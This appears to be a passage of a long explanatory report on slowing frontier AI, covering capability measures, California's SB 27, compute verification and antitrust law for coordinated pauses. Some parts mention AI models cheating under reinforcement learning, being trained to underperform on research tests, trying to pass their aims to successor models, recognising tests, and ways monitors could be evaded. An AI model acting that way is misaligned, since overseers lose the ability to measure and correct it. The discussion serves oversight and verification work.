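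OpenAI published its own scores to start the discussion, even though doing so gives competitors a clearer view of its progress. Nobody can tell from the scores where the first limit should go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers know what models could do at 0.76, but not what models will be able to do at 0.70.

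### What perplexity misses

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's own scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Some of Kaplan's figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, compare OpenAI's loss with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

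| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but only the third-best index score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130 and 140 on the index.

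Similarly, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress between the two models. Progress also sped up in those years. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score on another general index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

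In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A perplexity limit could therefore, at best, slow progress to about 52% of its previous speed, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. The estimate could also understate how much progress a limit would miss, because developers subject to one would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict.

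Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change its score by changing how it trains or tests a model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter, but it could still be very capable. Real evasions would be subtler. Scores also can't yet be compared between companies, because each company tests on its own private code. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how quickly two companies' scores are improving. A shared set of test texts could fix this, but somebody would have to keep it out of everyone's training data.

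Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The concern is reasonable, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever behaviour scores well, and that sometimes includes cheating. But Kaplan is guessing how companies would respond, and this objection has much weaker support than his first.

The two companies may be closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as using loss "and other measurements". According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those measures are closer to the danger, but they have problems too. For instance, a company might train a model to do badly on a test of AI research to stay under a limit. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect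 this by training the model further on such tasks and checking whether its hidden ability appeared.

### Should a limit depend on proof of safety?

All the limits described so far would apply equally to careful and careless companies. The alternative is to let a company continue for as long as it can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Amodei's capability thresholds work this way because they require matching improvements in safety and security.

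The AI Futures Project described a more numerical version in August. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the next period would end in disaster, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk each month. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months, the total chance of disaster would reach about 40%. The group admits that the figure is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The group defends the figure by arguing that the risk might be around 75% with no slowdown.

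If the assessors were good, a risk limit would work better than a cap. Suppose a company caught its model trying to pass its own aims on to the next model. Working more slowly might help a little, but the company would need to stop using that model, and a risk limit would give it a reason to. It would also reward companies for choosing safer methods that cost more. A risk limit would slow development most when the danger was greatest, whereas a constant cap would cause most of its delay early, while models are still relatively weak.

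Nobody can yet estimate these risks well. Companies would press the assessors for favourable answers, and a government could use a doubtful estimate to punish a company it disliked. A cap that applied the same percentage to everyone would be much harder to abuse. In August the AI Futures Project regarded a well-run system of risk limits as the ideal, but by December Lifland was arguing that it was the wrong way to pace AI development for now and that compute caps were more promising. According to elifland and romeo, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers using risk assessments to decide whether a company may use a model internally.

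Much of this dispute is about timing. Companies could soon start measuring a percentage of compute, though it is a poor measure of danger, while a safety case for a model that does most of its maker's research would need evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce. It makes sense to begin with a cap or a waiting period and replace it with safety cases as the science improves. But the crude limit could become permanent, or a company could treat staying within it as proof that its models are safe.

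### California's draft law

In December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill in the California legislature with both a compute cap and a waiting period. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a draft that leaves blank the percentage for the cap and the length of the wait. The cap would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 calculations. During the waiting period, they could still train, test and sell a new model or use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. From July 2027, a state agency could add other limits on the rate of progress.

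Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026) hope the bill will pass and have advised one of its sponsors. They think that, quite optimistically, it could gain a year or so. Their main worry is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Methods have improved so much that a new model just under that line can probably beat a larger one that is several months old. Companies could then do their research with the smaller model without ever having to wait, so the exemption would bring back the weakness of a limit on total training compute. Lifland and colleagues want to remove or revise it.

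They found other gaps. A startup could use a frontier company's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might get back to the company. Each developer could also choose how to count its calculations, and would naturally pick the method that made its research share look smallest.

Both limits would start on April 1, 2027, which is very fast for legislation but may still be too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks there is about an even chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by May.

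## Whether compliance can be checked

California's bill, Amodei's waiting period and both treaty plans depend on someone finding out whether developers respect the limits. *Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. If distrust is all that stops two sides from pacing, as in an assurance game, good verification could be enough to make an agreement possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise argues that the political feasibility of an agreement between states can depend on whether they can tell who is complying. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, which compares international efforts on AI, lists no existing initiative that provides for verification.

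Inspectors would need to know where the world's AI chips are, what the chips are doing, and what research people are doing away from them. Most proposals start with the chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies have the computing power for frontier work. Research is harder to check, because a better training method may be a few lines of code.

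### How quickly a check has to work

Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project, whatever happened in earlier months. The project has an 80% chance of staying hidden for one month, and a 0.8^*n* chance of staying hidden for *n* months. The chance of discovery is therefore about 93% over twelve months (1 − 0.8^12), but only about 49% over three (1 − 0.8^3).

Whether a given team of inspectors is good enough depends on the breakout time, which is how long a cheating country needs to build something dangerous. If it needs a year, the inspectors will almost certainly discover the project before it is finished. If it needs three months, it has a slightly better than even chance of finishing undetected. Other countries also need time to respond. If that takes a month, the inspectors must discover a three-month project within its first two months, and the chance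 of that is 36%.

To reach 93% within three months, inspectors would need a 59% chance of discovery each month. They could get closer by combining methods. Two independent methods that each have a 20% chance of discovery per month would together give 36% a month and 74% over three months. But real methods are rarely independent, and neither are successive months. A site hidden well enough to escape notice in January will probably escape it in February too, so the 93% is probably an overestimate.

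AI progress can also weaken a verification system without anyone tampering with it. If better methods halve the breakout time, inspectors have half as long to find the same project.

### Where the chips are

New chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU* (the kind of chip that does most AI work), point to the three companies that make the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Countries would normally refuse to transfer chips outside this system and would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

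Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be technically sufficient today, because nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. They leave aside whether governments and chipmakers would accept it.

Tracking new chips does not find the ones already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but knew which buildings housed only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence agencies should be able to find more. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips had no known owner. Plan A assumes that a cheating country could hide 1.5% of chips. Even if that percentage applied to the whole world's stock, it would be about 300,000 chips, so the number with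 unknown owners may already be larger.

| Method | State in December 2026 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible with existing means, but no worldwide system exists | Chips sold earlier or diverted on the way |
| Declarations of data centres | Could start as soon as countries agreed | Sites that an owner leaves out |
| Visits by inspectors, with cameras left behind | Could start as soon as inspectors had access | Undeclared sites |
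| Satellite images | Work for large sites | Most sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Usable as supporting evidence | Sites whose demand blends in with their surroundings |
| Location checks built into chips | Proposed | Older chips that lack them |

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this method is reliable above about 10 megawatts, the demand of roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may fail below that. At the speed assumed for Plan S, 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's upper limit for a training run in just over a day. Plan S also calls for finding 16-chip clusters, which would need only about 16 kilowatts, roughly what two home car chargers use. Satellites can therefore help to find a very large secret project, but they are not enough to enforce the treaty's limits.

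Inspectors could fill part of the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. For suspected undeclared sites, countries could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection of any facility at short notice and gives the country concerned no right to refuse. But no member has ever used this power, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. If countries were too cautious to use a similar power over AI, it would do little to raise the monthly chance of discovery.

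Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as better methods reduce the number of chips a violation requires, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other checks do. Smaller sites leave fewer traces and fit in far more buildings. Tracking new chips reduces this problem by stopping a hidden stock from growing. The search would then need to succeed mainly at the start of an agreement, and any chips it missed would gradually wear out. However, better methods would also make each surviving chip more useful, so a hidden stock could become more dangerous even as it aged.

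### What the chips are doing

A company can declare every chip it owns and still use them for forbidden training, so inspectors also need to check what the chips are used for. Amodo, a hardware company, is developing tools for this. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it says a developer might have to prove, for example, that its chips are only running finished models (inference) and not training new ones, that a model used for research has passed certain tests, or that a training run uses the agreed code and data.

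#### Checks on the chip and its power supply

One way to check compliance is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip, which the chip's owner cannot alter, signs a statement about the software the chip is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this method still needs research before it can support an agreement. The versions the paper describes could not cover a job spread across several chips, and frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands.

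Rival governments may not trust processors they did not make themselves. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, advises each side to distrust such processors even after inspecting them. Nobody has yet found a way to prove that an advanced chip was not sabotaged in its supply chain.

A sensor outside the chip avoids some of this problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a coil around a GPU's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training or running a finished model. Software learned the pattern of permitted work, without needing examples of cheating, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When an operator alternated forbidden training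 with permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

These are excellent results for a prototype, but the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on each of 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though a single false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could treat training as normal and never raise an alarm.

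#### Recording the traffic and re-running samples

Cankaya proposes a more thorough system, which someone could add to existing data centres using parts that are already on sale:

1. Simple devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the data that passes between the chips and the outside.
2. For each piece of work, the inspecting side receives only a hash, which would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The owner keeps the data.
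3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data.
4. Computers cut off from all networks run the work again and check that they get the recorded result.
5. Only an answer in an agreed form, such as "no forbidden training found", leaves the building.

Inspectors can keep the cost down by re-running a random sample of jobs instead of all of them. If one job in every 1,000 is forbidden, a sample of 3,000 will include at least one forbidden job with probability 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. They need about the same number of samples whether the data centre runs a million jobs or a billion. But sampling cannot find a job that nobody recorded, so the system also needs guards, cameras and occasional inspections to make sure that the taps cover every cable.

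Cankaya argues that the inspectors' task is easier than ordinary computer security, because an intruder needs to succeed only once, while a country cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time. The country will be deterred if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the harm it would then suffer, exceeds what it expects to gain. This works only if the other side can tell cheating from a malfunction. A hash may fail to match because of a software fault or a cosmic ray. If inspectors ignored such errors, countries could pass off cheating as a malfunction, but if they treated every error as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that would eventually establish the cause.

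Engineers have built parts of such a system. Amodo is testing network taps and workload re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record all of a cluster's traffic. The gateway would provide raw evidence of what the chips had done, but someone would still have to decide whether the work was allowed.

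*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related commercial tool that checks a small fraction of the requests customers send to an AI service, to catch a seller that substitutes a cheaper model or charges for too much text. Such a seller wants to save money and will probably give up if cheating becomes expensive, but a state that thinks superintelligence would decide its future will try much harder to cheat.

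#### How close the tools are

The forum essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out what it would take to be confident that chips limited to running finished models were not also training new ones. At least one of these would have to work:

- tests that account for more than 95% of a chip's computation, so that little remains for hidden work
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would interrupt any hidden training
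- re-running outputs so accurately that hidden messages could use less than 0.01% of their capacity

The last of these is difficult because the same calculation can round slightly differently on different chips. Checkers have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat could use to carry data. The essay's author knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's effort into showing that chips only run finished models. Even a reliable tool for this would not cover compute caps or waiting periods, which allow some training and so require checking that the training obeys a limit. That check is probably harder. Running a finished model can also be harmful if the model is doing AI research.

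The AI Futures Project expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years to develop, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the scenario. Cankaya aims to install a system within weeks or months, but that period starts only once engineers have a working design. Either timeline would be slow compared with Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), written by supporters of a slowdown, argues that compliance could already be checked through "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, where they could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of compute use, question employees and examine the hardware. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors with this much access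 could probably enforce rules that sensors can't check, such as a ban on letting AI agents start training runs on their own. They would still miss a project that the company or its government ran elsewhere, so whole-lab inspection also depends on knowing where the chips are.

### Audited compute disclosures

Agreements among companies in one country may not need protection against a hostile state. For such agreements, Larsen and Dean proposed *verified compute allocation disclosures* in November 2026. These are the audited reports that their compute cap relies on.

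The company's log of each research job records the job's owner, the chips it uses and for how long, and the code and data involved. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated work to its origin. If a model is answering questions, the log also records whether its answers will be used for training.

The company uses both AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs, and it converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. It also estimates how much of its compute is idle. Idle chips make up 7% of Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, so an auditor would need to check that they were idle.

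Finally, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, estimates its own error and lists any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used, so that outsiders can judge whether it labeled them fairly.

Larsen and Dean concede that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. Under a cap, companies would have a strong reason to use compute that the auditor could not see or to mislabel research. Executives might lie, or their employees might mislead them. Larsen and Dean argue that a stronger auditing system, which nobody has yet tried, could keep the error at about 6% even under serious pressure to cheat. They published the proposal quickly because they thought it urgent, and they say they are not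 very confident in any particular detail.

If the figure means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%. That is 40% more compute than it reported, but by the earlier square-root estimate, research would go only about 18% faster. An error of that size would weaken a cap without making it pointless. It would be much more worrying under a treaty with a low ceiling, because 6% of a large company's chips could be enough for a forbidden training run.

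*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every kind of pacing needs something like verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute. To enforce a waiting period, for example, an auditor must know that none of the company's own jobs is running the restricted model, and that no outside firm is using it for research and passing back the results. Auditors must check that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no others. They could look for undisclosed chips by comparing the company's records with what its suppliers sold it.

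A false disclosure should also have consequences. Larsen and Dean would first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move them into financial reports or a law with serious penalties. They expect that a chief executive who is liable for the numbers will want to check them too. That would help even if the outside auditor were weak, though it would help less if the chief executive had decided to cheat.

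### Research away from the chips

The research restrictions in Plan S are much harder to verify than its limits on training. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Plan S would let anyone own up to 16 H100s without declaring them. A research group could therefore develop such methods on chips it was allowed to keep, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

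The group would then need to test its ideas on a larger scale, where many of them fail. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods. A secret project could then use its discoveries only on chips that were also secret. This check is one of the most promising because inspectors wouldn't have to find the original research, but it needs further development.

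Scher lists 28 possible measures and ranks them informally by cost and benefit. Some of them have long histories in other fields:

| Measure | Precedent | Readiness | Cost to privacy or secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting and paying whistleblowers | The US securities regulator has paid them over $2 billion since 2010 | Could start now | Low |
| Interviewing researchers | Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may question staff | Could start now | Researchers may reveal unrelated secrets or face pressure |
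| International search warrants | The same convention's short-notice inspections | Needs agreement on who would approve them | Foreigners could search private and government property |
| Auditors who work inside companies | US nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 | Needs access to the companies | Auditors see trade secrets |
| Automated review of research code | Software that looks for security flaws | Needs development | The reviewing system reads everything |
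| Monitoring software on work computers | Companies and secret government programmes use it | Exists, but outside inspectors have not overseen it | Constant surveillance of employees |
| Review before publication | American laws on nuclear and patent secrecy | Needs new rules for AI | Officials can suppress research |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. A whistleblower could expose a project that satellites cannot detect, and a country could offer asylum to the whistleblower's family. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to focus on. He also guesses, in what he calls a speculative figure, that making the research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law.

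Other measures give much weaker evidence. Lie detectors are not reliable enough for screening, though Scher thinks they might prompt further investigation. Testing models for unexplained improvements could expose forbidden research, but only if the developer hands over the model. Models are also getting better at recognising tests.

The most serious problem comes from AI that can do the research itself. Today a secret project needs experts, who could reveal it. Once AI can replace them, a project needs only chips and a capable model, and whistleblowers become much less useful. Inspectors could partly offset this by reading all of the AI's work, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than reading a person's, but they could do so only on chips they already monitored. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem and remains unsure how easily countries could verify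 limits on research.

Measures like these could also do harm even if they catch no one. Scher warns that a government could use them to suppress political opponents or legitimate science, and that even well-meaning officials might block harmless research. He suggests protections such as having a researcher's own country oversee interviews and requiring approval for searches from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. These protections also give the host country a chance to obstruct an investigation or warn the people under investigation. A regime that gave host governments less control would be better at finding state projects but more dangerous to the people it searched.

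### What inspection gives away

The more inspectors need to know, the more secrets they may learn. Counting chips reveals little about how a company trains its models. Re-running its work can involve the model's weights, the company's training methods and its customers' private conversations. Investigating its research may expose nearly everything it plans to do. Few companies would show this to a competitor, and few governments would want a military rival to see it.

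One of researchers' main subjects is how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a model's weights. More than 100 researchers met to discuss this in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Amodo prefers "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a few claims that outsiders may check and keep the rest private.

Cankaya's system follows the same principle. The inspecting country never takes the data away, and each side uses its own equipment to confirm important results. The owner receives a copy of everything the inspectors' devices send out, so it can check for stolen information. Inspectors would come from different backgrounds and watch one another. These measures make theft harder, but a spy could try to exploit each new device in a data centre.

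*Zero-knowledge proofs* may eventually offer a cleaner way to check compliance. They let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that a training run stayed under its limit while keeping the code and data secret. Cankaya would switch to these proofs once they become practical for AI.

An AI Frontiers article argues that losing secrets to inspectors would be acceptable and would change less than people fear, because companies already lose secrets when employees change jobs, publish papers or post discoveries on internal message boards, and a determined state can steal most of the rest. The article adds that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

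An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but an inspector who reads an AI company's code may learn exactly how to train its models. Besides affecting the company's profits, this could undermine the agreement itself. Scher wants to keep advanced methods from spreading because they would help secret projects, but whole-lab inspection would show them to representatives of the country best able to run such a project. The leakage matters less if the two countries already have similar methods or if inspectors have good reason to believe that neither has many hidden chips.

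Switching chips off avoids most of this conflict, since an inspector can confirm that a chip has no power without learning anything about its software. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then let countries turn the data centres back on. Until those tools exist, the agreement that is easiest to verify is also one of the most disruptive, because it would stop the AI services people already use as well as training.

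## Whether competing companies can lawfully agree and keep their promises

Even if inspectors could confirm that every frontier company had paused, the companies might break the law by agreeing to pause. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. Amodei recognised the problem in September and asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

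### Why a joint pause may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply it through a *rule of reason*, under which they weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, or in themselves, and will not hear any justification for them. They ordinarily treat *output restrictions*, in which competitors agree to limit what they develop or sell, the same way.

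Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause closely resembles an output restriction. If a court classified it as one, the companies could not defend themselves by showing that the pause had made the world safer.

Companies would have some grounds to argue that a court should judge their agreement under the rule of reason rather than treat it as automatically illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an output restriction because a sports league cannot exist unless competitors agree on some rules. The league still lost. Felstead notes that courts may also hesitate to condemn a type of arrangement they have little experience with, and a pause in AI development would be unfamiliar to them.

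But the rule of reason might not help much, because it weighs an agreement's effects on competition, and a safety benefit may not count as one. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. That hope is reasonable, but few companies would want to risk their future on it. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

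On September 18, six days after the leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slower pace, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026).

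A plaintiff will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Rivals who merely act alike have not conspired, even if each knows what the others are doing, and executives who say in public that AI should advance more slowly have not obviously promised one another anything. A weaker commitment gives the companies a better defence, but it is also less likely to slow AI development.

### Coordinated pausing as a test case

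Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out in 2023 how a joint pause might run. A failed safety test would trigger it, so companies would not have to pick a date in advance. The scheme has five steps:

1. *Testing.* Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design a biological weapon.
2. *Individual pause.* If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer does the same for similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
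3. *Coordinated pause.* Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. *Investigation.* The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. *Restart.* Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the test it failed.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Companies would first disagree about what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous. Alaga and Schuett don't set that threshold or define a "similar" model. For example, OpenAI's research model would presumably have failed a test of hacking ability in July 2026, and Anthropic and Google would then have had to decide which of their own models resembled it. A broad definition would let one company's failed test stop the whole industry, while a narrow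 one would let rivals continue after changing a few details.

Companies that publish their models' weights could not complete the second step, because they cannot restrict access to a model that others have downloaded. Alaga and Schuett therefore propose that participants keep the weights of their frontier models private. This would exclude many leading Chinese developers unless they stopped publishing those weights.

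The scheme comes in four versions. Felstead's analysis suggests that their legal risks differ a great deal:

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Who checks | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | The other developers | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
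| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that its rivals also use | The auditor | Uncertain |
| Required pausing | A law | A regulator | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Alaga and Schuett want legal requirements eventually, but they find the mutual auditor especially promising because companies might accept it sooner. Each company would sign a contract with the auditor rather than with its competitors. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. Still, the arrangement would operate as a restraint among competitors, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

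Alaga and Schuett also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could make pausing a condition of membership. They imagine this would avoid the antitrust problem, though they stress that they are not antitrust experts. The engineers' case is a reason to doubt this, because the ban on competitive bidding was also an association's rule for its members.

Antitrust enforcers would have good reason to look closely at any of these arrangements. A leading company could fake a failure to hold back its rivals, and a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hope transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers would discourage both.

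A company could also break a pause agreement and pay damages, since courts often award those instead of forcing a party to do what it promised. Alaga and Schuett propose penalties large enough to deter this, or having cloud providers cut off a company that breaks its word. But a court will generally not enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, so if the pause were unlawful, the companies that kept to it would have no legal remedy against one that cheated.

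### What could make an agreement lawful

The simplest solution is for a law to require the pause. Amodei's proposed capability thresholds and the limits in California's SB 27 would both work this way. But Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Encouragement from officials protects companies much less than a law does. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to prop up prices by saying that officials had tacitly approved of it. The Defense Production Act already offers a more formal route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used this power during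 the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. To use it for pacing AI, they would have to decide that doing so also served national defence.

Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Latta's House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would do the same for AI security risks. It would also cover companies that coordinate strategies to reduce those risks through delay. In the Senate, supporters secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

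Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses. It would probably protect two companies that designed a safety test together, but it excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that have a time limit, respond to a specific danger and are open to review.

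The political obstacle to any exemption is that the companies asking for it also want regulation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" at that combination. Speaking for himself, he worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while an exemption let existing ones cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Critics of big technology companies were also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

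*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports an informal poll of unnamed experts. Most rejected an antitrust exemption, but many welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would probably respond to a particular plan.

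The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and took comments until May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). The old guidelines would have been little help with a pause, because they presumed that a research partnership was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it, and a pause that included every frontier developer would leave none. New guidelines could be more permissive, but they would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Attorneys general from at least 11 states have sent the agencies a submission that indicates their own enforcement priorities, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*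 (2026).

An independent standard-setter could define a good safety test and leave each company to decide what to do about the result, because American law guarantees the rule of reason for organisations that develop standards. If it started telling companies when to stop, it would raise the same problem as the mutual auditor.

European law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided that they restrict no more than necessary and do not eliminate competition. Joint safety testing could qualify. It would be hard to show that a pause by all the leading developers does not eliminate competition.

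Companies can still cooperate on safety in more modest ways. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. OpenAI and Anthropic had already run their safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to cause serious antitrust trouble, although companies should not discuss prices or release dates.

State legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked for much more than that in September. They requested a jointly negotiated pacing framework under which companies would coordinate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability, according to the New York State Assembly. This is close to the pausing agreement in the table, the version with the highest legal risk, and a letter from legislators would not protect a company that signed such an agreement.

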